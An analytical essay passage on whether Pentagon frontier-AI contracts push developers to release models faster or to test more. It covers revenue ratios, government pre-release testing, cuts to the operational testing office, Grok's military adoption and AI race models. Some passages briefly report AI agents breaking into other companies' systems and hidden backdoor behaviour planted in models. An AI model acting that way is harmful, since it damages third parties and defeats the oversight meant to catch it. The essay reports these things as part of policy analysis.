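If the Pentagon spent a full $200 million ceiling evenly over the 104 weeks of an agreement, the developer would receive about $1.92 million a week. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or about $769 million a week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is 400 times as much. The Pentagon actually obligated $2 million, or about $19,200 a week, and OpenAI's weekly revenue is 40,000 times that amount. Including the Cyber Command money, OpenAI's two agreements are worth about $5.5 million, which equals roughly 72 minutes of its total revenue at the third-quarter rate.

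The gap was smaller when the companies signed. Breaking Defense calculated in June 2025 that the $200 million was 2 percent of OpenAI's claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion. Spread over the agreement's extended two-year term, the ceiling is 1 percent of that revenue per year.

| Developer and date | Revenue per week | Ratio to full ceiling | Ratio to sum obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $192 million | 100 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
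| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $173 million | 90 to 1 | 9,000 to 1 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $769 million | 400 to 1 | 40,000 to 1 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1,308 million | 680 to 1 | 68,000 to 1 |

The Anthropic row for 2025 uses the $9 billion projection that Poulson cited, which dates from about five months after the award. Anthropic was growing quickly, so its revenue in July 2025 was probably lower and the ratio less extreme. The two companies also calculate revenue differently.

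Estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue have also changed. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, wrote that a figure of about $70 billion had come down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Even at $50 billion, revenue is 500 times the full ceiling, so the choice of estimate makes little difference to the argument.

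Google needed the money least, since it has a vast advertising business. How much xAI needed it is less clear. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) called the US government an "important new customer" for the company, then two years old. But xAI was burning through about $13 billion in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Awards $200M AI Contract to Musk's xAI*. At that rate, the full $200 million would have lasted less than six days.

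### Commercial rivalry as the other explanation

If the Pentagon isn't setting the pace of releases, the obvious alternative is competition for ordinary customers. Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026, partly because its Claude coding tool was popular, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI responded with new models, steep price cuts and more work on AI agents for businesses.

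OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in a single quarter, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound to demand for its newer models and its business products. The increase was about $3.3 billion, nearly 17 times the full Pentagon ceiling. After new models helped bring in that much, an executive would want to release the next one soon even without encouragement from the military.

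OpenAI is also under financial pressure. Its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the same quarter, and EconoTimes reported that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. For a quarter with $10 billion in revenue, that shortfall would be about $2.5 billion. A company that loses more than it takes in has to keep persuading investors that it is growing, and a strong new model is a good way to do that.

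The lead in model quality is even less secure than the lead in sales, because a rival can end it with one launch. Suppose a developer expects to have the best model for 13 weeks before a competitor overtakes it. If it delays its launch by a week for more testing and the competitor keeps to its schedule, the developer loses a thirteenth of its time in front. If leads last only six weeks, it loses a sixth. The more often the lead changes hands, the larger the share of its time in front a developer loses with each week of testing, whether or not the Pentagon is a customer.

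Rivalry is therefore enough to explain fast releases, but a contract could still make a company that is already hurrying release a little sooner. Finding out whether it would requires looking at a single decision, such as whether to cut a week of testing.

### A condition for cutting a week of testing

If OpenAI launches a model a week later, it loses only the extra revenue the model would have brought in that week, not the full $769 million, because people keep paying for its existing models. The 400 to 1 ratio therefore isn't quite the right comparison for this decision.

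Call that extra commercial gain C, and call the extra gain from defense customers D. Against these, the company has to set L, the added expected loss from skipping the week. L is the increase in the chance of a serious failure multiplied by what the failure would cost the company in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. A company that cares only about its own finances will cut the week if

C + D > L.

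Without the defense contract, it would cut the week if C > L. The contract therefore changes the decision only when

C < L < C + D.

If L is smaller than C, the company would have cut the week anyway, for commercial reasons. If L is larger than C + D, it keeps the week of testing even with the contract. (L leaves out harm to other people that the company never has to pay for, so a decision that passes this test can still be a reckless one.)

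To see how wide that middle range is, suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 5 percent. C is then about $38.5 million a week. The 5 percent and the larger prizes in the table are assumptions.

| What an earlier launch gains from defense | D | The contract changes the decision if L is between |
|---|---|---|
| A week's share of the sum obligated | $19,200 | $38.46 million and $38.48 million |
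| A week's share of the full ceiling | $1.9 million | $38.5 million and $40.4 million |
| 20 points more chance of winning $200 million | $40 million | $38.5 million and $78.5 million |
| 20 points more chance of winning $1 billion | $200 million | $38.5 million and $238.5 million |

Suppose also that a serious failure would cost OpenAI $4 billion. With a week's share of the full ceiling at stake, the contract changes the decision only if skipping the tests raises the chance of failure by between 0.96 and 1.01 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely, so in practice the contract would almost never change the decision. If a better chance at a $1 billion award is at stake instead, the range runs from 0.96 to nearly 6 points, and the contract could easily change the decision.

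Even the second row overstates the incentive to launch early, because it assumes that OpenAI would be paid for an extra week of Pentagon work if it launched a week earlier. Usually it wouldn't be. CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first", and the military's own approvals can take months after a model is public. If the model has to wait for those approvals either way, D is close to zero. The thirty-day rule doesn't change this much, since an earlier launch also brings an earlier deadline.

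However, the developers agreed to provide more than access to models on sale. The Intercept found that their engineers and policy experts were to join the Pentagon in "tabletop exercises", which simulate real situations, and that Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. A developer can do all of this with models that are already public, but it takes up the time of highly paid staff. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, $2 million pays for two of them for two years.

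### Where a contract could still tip the decision

The companies may well be losing money on these agreements, which weakens the argument that the contracts are too small to affect releases. A company that supplies engineers at a loss, or sells a year of ChatGPT to a whole agency for $1, must expect something else in return. The Pentagon would then be worth more to the company than it has paid so far, perhaps much more.

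The developers probably expect larger contracts later. An AFP report that SpaceWar carried in July 2025 described government and defense as a potential growth driver for the big AI companies. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, reported that the Pentagon's obligations under this type of contract, called an other transaction agreement, grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to nearly $17 billion in fiscal 2021 for prototypes and production, adjusted for inflation. Those figures cover every kind of technology, but they make a $1 billion AI award seem possible.

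Discounts have led to bigger sales on the civilian side. Google offered agencies a temporary 71 percent discount on Workspace, its office software, and the Department of Transportation used it in a major contract (*Transportation awards Google major contract after ‘OneGov’ deal*, Washington Technology, 2025). The discount ended on September 30. A fixed deadline can hurry the buyer, and it could also hurry the seller if the product wasn't finished.

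A large future award would give a developer reason to cut a week of testing only if the Pentagon were choosing on or near a known date and its choice depended on a model that the public didn't have yet. The published terms of the four agreements don't create that situation. Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests 1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions* reports that later phases depend on how well the prototypes perform and how useful they are to the military. A developer might improve its chances with a newer model, but it would hurt them if that model were unreliable.

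A defense contract may also be valuable because it reassures other buyers. When Google announced a deal with the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages military supplies, Kelly wrote that it "builds on the momentum" of the CDAO award. Conversely, Anthropic has warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors may care as well. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If its standing with the Pentagon added 0.01% to that, the gain would be $125 million, over 60 times what CDAO has obligated.

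A signal like this could be worth far more than the contract, but it has little to do with launch dates. The Pentagon's choice of the company reassures other buyers, and it would still reassure them if the next model came out in November instead of October. A bad failure after a rushed launch might undo some of that trust, in which case the contract would raise L as well as D and give the developer a reason to test for longer.

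So far, though, developers have had little reason to fear that. The Pentagon announced xAI's award days after its Grok chatbot had praised Hitler. xAI issued a patch and promised further safeguards, and the contract went ahead. If other developers concluded that the Pentagon would overlook an embarrassing failure, they would have no reason to add much to L because of the Pentagon.

The argument that the sums are small is weakest for a small developer. An imaginary company with revenue of $1 billion a year takes in about $19.2 million a week. If a new model would raise that by 5 percent, C is about $960,000. A week's share of the full $200 million ceiling is twice as much, so the contract would triple the expected loss the company was willing to accept to launch a week earlier. With the sum the Pentagon actually obligated, the increase is just 2 percent. For the contract to have the larger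 effect, the company would have to believe that the rest of the money was coming and that it depended on the launch.

xAI was the closest of the four to this position in July 2025. Its current owner, SpaceX, said in its own listing documents that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business, Mint reported. SpaceX sells much more to the government than chatbots. If its executives thought that a late Grok model would irritate the officials who also buy its rocket launches, D could be many times larger than anything in xAI's agreement.

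## The case that defense work adds testing, and how much the Pentagon does

Defense work could also lead a developer to test more. Security agencies can check things a company can't check alone, because the relevant facts are secret or collecting them would be a crime. A military that uses a model to plan operations has good reason to insist that it works.

Few people have argued at length that defense work adds testing. The nearest thing to an official statement of this view is a clause in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on military and intelligence AI that President Trump signed on June 5. He told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint "red-team" exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and security research "that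 the private sector cannot undertake alone". But Trump's stated aim is to protect American models, for example from rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers. A company could do all of this without finding out whether its model helps people build weapons.

### What an agency can test that a company can't

The clearest case is nuclear weapons. If a tester asks a model how to fix a flaw in a bomb design and gets a long, confident answer, the company's staff probably can't tell whether it is right, because the correct answer is classified. A government weapons scientist can, and can tell the company which kinds of question to block without explaining why. Anthropic has said it began such work in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. That was more than a year before its Pentagon agreement,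 so the agreement can't have prompted it.

Secrecy matters less for biological weapons because much of the science is public. One common test compares how far people get on a task, such as planning how to grow a dangerous virus, with and without the model's help. A company can hire biologists to run most of this testing. Agencies can add their knowledge of where real weapons programs got stuck, so the testers know which steps matter most.

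In a cyber test, the model gets access to a practice network and tries to find a flaw, break in and move from one machine to the next. Companies run these tests too, but the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, also knows about flaws and attack methods that aren't public, so it is better placed to judge how much damage the model could do to a real target.

Much of the government's pre-release testing goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with it in 2026, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. The agreements cover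 cyberattacks, biological risks and help with chemical weapons. CAISI says it has carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and OpenAI confirmed it handed over GPT-5.5 before launch. Officials did not name the models they had tested, so outsiders can't check whether any of the evaluations delayed a release.

None of this testing required a defense contract. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, Microsoft signed one without a 2025 award from CDAO, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs about ten months before the first award.

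### The June 2026 order on early access

Three days before the directive, Trump signed a separate executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order rules out any mandatory license or approval for new models.

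The 30 days are a compromise. The White House first proposed 90, then postponed a signing ceremony over worries that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note from the law firm Taft. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the government's 30 days.

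Whether the review delays a release depends on when it starts. The developer in the earlier example finishes training on August 20 and plans to release on October 15, after eight weeks of testing. If it gives the government the model on September 15, the review runs alongside the last month of its own tests and doesn't delay the release, but the reviewers see a model that might still change. If it waits until its own tests are finished, the government sees the final version, but the release moves to November 14. Most developers would probably choose the earlier review.

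A month is a long time in AI development. David Robinson, who recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. AP also notes that the Trump administration had earlier cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government. The voluntary review therefore partly replaces a requirement that the same administration removed.

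The review could also make the thirty-day rule easier to meet. If the NSA learns early how a model behaves, the Pentagon might need fewer checks of its own after public release. But access under the order comes with limits on use and disclosure, so officials may not be allowed to share the results.

### What the June directive requires

The June 5 directive sets requirements for both speed and testing. On speed, Trump wants the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". He gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing so that they can adopt new models quickly and catch up with what the public already has.

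Agencies have to use "rigorous" measures to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable and that people can control it. The NSA and the intelligence agencies had the same 120 days to submit standard test methods to the White House. Trump also called for a test range for national security AI, if Congress pays for it.

All of these duties fall on the government, and none requires a developer to test a model for longer before public release. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the directive as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That seems right about the emphasis, although the directive contains more testing requirements than Hegseth's January memorandum, which treated test and evaluation mainly as a source of delay.

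The directive could affect developers more once agencies turn it into contract terms. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects this to happen. A developer might then have to show that its model is reliable and controllable to keep its contract. That requirement would be the best evidence yet that defense work adds testing, provided it applied before public release and not just before military deployment.

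Trump also told agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. Those policies include both quick access and reliability, so a company could in theory lose its contract for holding a model back or for delivering an unreliable one. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though, developers will probably worry more about losing a contract for holding a model back.

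Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a developer finds a dangerous fault a week after launch, it can fix the public version that day but needs approval before making a material change to the military one. A careful company might therefore test for longer before delivery. It might also leave a minor fault unfixed to avoid the paperwork.

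### The August 2026 talks

A White House official told CNN that the framework for early access was complete by August 3. Officials were due to meet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the next day to discuss it. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

The public knows little about what the companies agreed to. The framework covers voluntary tests of a model's hacking abilities, but the White House did not say what those tests measure or how it would report the results (Khaleej Times, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, 2026). OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the center of the testing. *White House to meet with top AI companies* (Gold, CNN, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as hoping for a process that lets companies deploy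 models "safely and quickly". The framework offers the government up to a month of testing, and OpenAI at least hoped it would also make launches more predictable.

Gold also reported that officials had recently acted to block or postpone launches of some advanced models because of safety concerns, but she didn't name the models or explain how officials did it. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026) quotes a letter in which five Democratic senators warned Trump against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models. They seem to have had similar actions in mind, and they wanted Congress to make the testing permanent.

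These delays show the government slowing releases while the Pentagon wanted new models faster. But the delays came before the framework was ready, and neither account connects them with a defense contract.

| Testing | Basis | Needs a defense contract? | Delayed a public release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests with the Energy Department | Voluntary partnership | No | No known case |
| CAISI's pre-release evaluations | Voluntary agreements with Commerce | No | No known case |
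| Cyber tests under the June 2 order | Voluntary framework | No | No known case; the delays CNN reported came earlier |
| CDAO's risk assessments during the prototypes | Prototype agreements | Yes | No known case |

A contract might still make a company more willing to cooperate. In the Defense One article *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) described the companies as pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". If they offered safety measures partly to protect their government sales, then those sales contributed somewhat to safety.

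Anthropic doesn't fit this idea well. The Pentagon had excluded it in March, yet it was due at the August meeting and was working with the White House on its latest model releases. It has also signed the voluntary AI accord, whose signers agreed to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported. Meta has signed too, though it had no 2025 award and was not among the companies in the May agreements. Companies evidently have other reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding a law that would force them to.

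### Why the buyer's own checks matter

Voluntary testing would probably have gone ahead without the contracts, so the third position depends more on whether the Pentagon is a demanding customer. If it refused to buy unreliable models, developers would have a reason to find and fix faults before launch. The military mostly uses versions of public models, so ordinary customers would benefit too.

Defense work adds testing only if the Pentagon checks. If it doesn't, developers lose a reason to test more, but that alone doesn't lead them to cut the testing they already do. Suppose a developer tests each model for eight weeks because its own safety framework and its commercial customers require it. The Pentagon then announces reliability trials that take three more weeks of preparation, and the developer does that work before launch, bringing its testing to eleven weeks. If the Pentagon later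 drops the trials, the developer can go back to eight weeks. It would cut testing to six only if something else changed, such as a rival's launch or a deadline attached to a large award.

Stricter trials also wouldn't guarantee the full eleven weeks. The Pentagon's test and evaluation usually comes after public release, so the developer could launch on its old schedule and do the extra work on the military version. It might also do less of its own testing where it trusted the government to catch the problem. For example, if it expected the NSA to look for dangerous hacking abilities, it could move some of its own security staff to other work.

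So evidence that the Pentagon tests poorly counts against the claim that defense contracts add testing, but it only weakly supports the claim that they reduce it.

### Cuts to the operational testing office

The Pentagon's main independent check on new equipment is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, and it reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

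On May 27, 2025, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agreement took effect, Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. The office had 94 employees, 82 civilians and 12 service members, according to The Washington Times (2025). He ordered it to keep 46 people, including 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly.

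The cut sounds larger in later accounts because they count posts, some of them apparently vacant. In an August 12, 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of the armed services committees cite a GAO finding that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also say that the office's budget fell by almost 80 percent.

GAO's investigators reported several effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and the briefing attached to it, which the letter quotes at length:

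- The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. The remaining staff still had to take on more programs each, or programs in fields they didn't know well.
- For about two months after the contractor support ended, staff had no access to the central store of test data.
- Some staff worried that the military services might use faster purchasing routes to avoid operational testing. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programs on one of those routes.

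GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, so the public can see less of what testers find.

Former officials were less worried when Hegseth announced the cut. They told Defense One that it might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). The military services run most of the tests themselves, and the office checks their work. This is somewhat reassuring, although the lawmakers' letter refers to the services reducing their own testing capacity too.

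The cut probably removed few direct checks on chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The office oversees programs such as aircraft and missiles, and a small prototype agreement for office software seems unlikely to be on its list. The cut matters more when a model later becomes part of a targeting system that the office would once have examined closely.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon. None of the agencies was systematically recording what it had learned, including which contract terms on testing worked well. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should start doing so. The contracts in the sample date from before March 2025, so they don't show how CDAO handled the frontier developers, but the lack of records suggests that CDAO had few written lessons to draw on when it wrote its agreements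 with them.

### CDAO's answer on how it had vetted the models

Soon after the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done to establish that the four companies' models could be trusted for military work. A defense official replied that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks of frontier AI models" as part of the prototype work. The official also mentioned "risk management practices" but declined to elaborate when asked.

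According to the answer, the assessment comes after the award. This isn't unreasonable for a prototype, since nobody can test a planning tool before it is built. But the official described no checks on the underlying models, which already existed and which CDAO could have tested before signing.

Shanahan thought the Pentagon had mishandled an easy question. He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon official should have said CDAO would work closely with the companies to understand their testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. With the weights, government testers could examine a model directly instead of only asking it questions. An Anthropic official said "we do not share our model weights" and pointed instead to the company's "rigorous safety testing" and its rankings on public leaderboards. OpenAI,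 Google and xAI did not reply.

Shanahan thinks officials need both the companies' test results and the ability to run their own tests before they use a model in operations. By this account, the Pentagon was getting some of the companies' results, but outsiders could not tell how much testing it was able to do itself.

Khlaaf accepts that some experiments don't need test and evaluation, but she argued that these did because CDAO had said the models would help with "critical national security challenges". She also argued that a trial can do harm even if it never goes beyond a trial. If the Pentagon trains a model further on military data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data from the model's answers. Someone could also plant hidden behavior that a commercial model shows only under certain conditions. She thinks even routine office use carries some risk, because small errors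 in paperwork can build up and feed into a decision that gets people killed.

Her argument is strongest for models that handle sensitive data and weaker for a tool that drafts travel forms. She is right that independent assessment used to be normal for critical military systems. A developer that expected such an assessment in 2025 would have had a reason to prepare, but CDAO gave no sign in its answer that one was coming.

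### How Grok reached military networks

Grok is the best test of whether the Pentagon acts on bad results, because other parts of the government had examined it and found problems. An NSA review in November 2024 found security weaknesses in Grok that other models, such as Claude, didn't have. GSA later concluded that Grok-4 fell short of the "safety and alignment expectations" for general government use. It called the model sycophantic and easy to corrupt with biased data, and left it off an experimental platform for federal employees. The Wall Street Journal reported these findings in an investigation, which The News International summarized in *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*.

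The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and then stepped down, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's reporting, quoted in a March 15 letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept adding uses for Grok. On January 12, 2026, Hegseth announced at SpaceX's headquarters that the military would add Grok to its networks, which he aimed to do by the end of the month, according to BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy*. In February, the Pentagon and xAI agreed on Grok's use in classified systems. Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's terms by then, which made another supplier more valuable. Gregory Allen, an AI adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said then that he didn't consider Grok and Claude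 "peers in performance" for the Pentagon's needs.

In her March letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had done any test and evaluation of Grok "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". She also asked whether it had made xAI fix the problems that the NSA and GSA had found.

The military has also used Grok in combat. In June, *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reported on a sworn statement in which Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Stanley was writing in support of xAI's data center near Memphis, which the NAACP had sued over air pollution, so he had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. In the quoted passages, he doesn't mention how often the model was wrong.

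Grok became available on GenAI.mil for unclassified work on August 31, seven months after Hegseth's target. Strikes came before office work, the reverse of the order a cautious buyer would choose. The delay might have included testing, but the Pentagon's launch announcement cites only accreditation at impact level 5. The Department of War has said elsewhere that this certification makes the tools on GenAI.mil "secure for operational use", but a security approval doesn't show whether Grok gives correct answers or whether xAI has fixed the faults that GSA found.

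Some of those faults may be gone. The NSA's review predates Grok-4, and the Pentagon's announcement doesn't name the version it launched. Officials may also have tested Grok thoroughly in secret, since much of its military use is classified.

A bad report from GSA kept Grok off a civilian platform, but the Pentagon still brought the model into classified systems and then onto its main portal. That gave xAI little reason to add a month of testing to its next model to please the military, though it also gave the company no particular reason to test for less time.

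In her July letter, Warren raised the same problem for the other developers. She asked what testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task. She noted that when the Pentagon announced the May agreements, the only evidence of success it had offered was how much people used AI, with more than 1.3 million staff writing tens of millions of prompts in five months. Reflection, one of the eight companies in those agreements, hadn't yet publicly released a model.

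## What race models and earlier military buying predict

There is little direct evidence on how defense contracts change what AI developers do. Economic theory and the Pentagon's earlier purchases give some idea of what to expect, though both fit frontier developers imperfectly.

The condition for cutting a week of testing assumed that rivals' schedules were fixed. But if one developer launches a week early, the others may cut a week too, and then all of them have tested less and none has gained an advantage. Researchers study this problem with race models.

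### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

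A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.5, Team B has 1.2, and e is 0.5. If both take full precautions, A wins 0.5 to 0.2. But B can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.65, which raises its score to 0.55. Winning that way is worth 0.65 to B on average, compared with 0.5 if it lets A win safely. So B has a reason to cut safety, and A then has to cut its own to stay ahead.

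A can stop at a safety level of 0.6, where its score is 0.9. B could beat that score only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to B. Losing to A is worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so B gives up. The more capable team still wins, but now with a 40 percent chance of disaster. More generally, when teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

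### A prize for the leader, or money for everyone

The model has no customers, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a buyer offers a contract worth b, which it pays only if there is no disaster. If the whole contract goes to the winner, A's safety becomes

s = (lead in capability) × (1 + b) / (e + b).

If the buyer splits the contract equally between the two teams, it becomes

s = (lead in capability) × (1 + b/2) / e.

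| Contract | Winner gets | Loser gets | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.25, all to the winner | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.25, split equally | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 32.5% |
| 0.01, all to the winner | 1.01 | 0.5 | 0.594 | 40.6% |
| 0.01, split equally | 1.005 | 0.505 | 0.603 | 39.7% |

A contract for the winner alone widens the gap between winning and losing, so B will take more risk to avoid losing and A has to cut safety further. If both teams are paid, the gap stays at 0.5, but each team has more to lose in a disaster, so both are more careful. If the buyer paid both teams even after a disaster, the contract would have no effect on safety.

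The last two rows are closer to the Pentagon's agreements in size, since a year's share of the full ceiling was about 1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue in June 2025. A prize of that size changes the risk by less than one percentage point in either direction. Revenue is only a rough measure of the value of winning, but a better measure would have to give a very different result for the contract to matter much.

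*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) comes closest to modeling a buyer who pays several suppliers. It changes the same model so that the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. All the firms value those causes to some extent, so losing is less bad for them. Suppose A and B agree that the winner will give away 40 percent of its profits, and each considers this a quarter as bad as losing the money in a disaster. The chance of disaster in the example then falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. But 40 percent is a far larger share of the whole prize than the Pentagon controls.

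The economists Naudé and Dimitri (2018) argue in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that taxes and public procurement could make a race less intense by reducing what contestants stand to gain and encouraging them to cooperate. They also find that an intermediate prize, available before the race ends, improves research quality but makes it more likely that someone builds the dominant system. A prototype agreement looks more like an intermediate prize than a tax.

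Paying several suppliers can also raise the risk of disaster if the money helps the weaker ones catch up. Suppose B uses its half of the 0.25 contract to raise its capability from 1.2 to 1.3. A's lead shrinks to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.45, and the chance of disaster rises to 55 percent, which is higher than if the winner got the whole contract.

The Pentagon's 2025 awards were closer to the split contract, because all four developers got the same contract ceiling, and the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers by May 2026. Hegseth's plan to base future funding on how much people use each system is closer to a prize for the leader. If the Pentagon carries out that plan and spends much more than it has so far, the model predicts some loss of safety.

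Armstrong and colleagues' model fits a single large award with a deadline better than it fits ordinary launches, so its percentages should not be read as forecasts. It assumes one race with one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. But frontier developers launch new AI models every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next. The trade-off also varies by test, since some tests take time without adding much safety while others find serious problems in an afternoon.

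### How later models change the result

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, enmity (e) of 0.5, and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.9, the average chance of disaster is 10 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, 60 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 45 percent if everyone knows both. At higher enmity, sharing all this information can become the most dangerous case.

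Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the earlier model's assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a lead only improves a state's odds. The size of the improvement depends on a number they call decisiveness. With a decisiveness of 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning; with 50, it gives more than 99 percent. They found that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close.

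More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in the model. If the Pentagon chooses a single supplier, a small lead can decide who gets all the business. A developer that is slightly behind has less reason to take a risk to get ahead if the Pentagon keeps several suppliers on the same network, because it still has some of the business.

A newer model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two kinds of payment. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the leading lab wins a prize, while every lab also has a stake that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would remove enough danger, and the minimum reduction it requires is its "hurdle". A hurdle of 1 percent means that the month must lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by at least 0.01.

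With three racing labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule that sets one pace for all of them. In Gan's formula, a contract that adds 1 percent to the leader's prize raises the hurdle by about 0.04 percentage points, while giving the same money equally to all three labs lowers it by about 0.04 points. These effects are in the same direction as in the simpler model, and they are very small in both.

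Adding a fourth lab raises the hurdle to 10.6 percent, an increase roughly sixty times as large as the one from the contract. A defense contract that kept an extra competitor in the race could therefore do more harm than one that rewarded the leader. It seems unlikely that a contract kept any of the four developers of 2025 in the race, because all had far larger sources of money, but this is more plausible for a young company such as Reflection. The result also assumes that each lab carries a smaller share of the total risk as more labs join. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of risk, a fourth lab makes the others race slightly less hard, although total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

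These figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into developing stronger AI models. Because Gan chose the speed of the race, the model isn't evidence that real developers are racing that fast.

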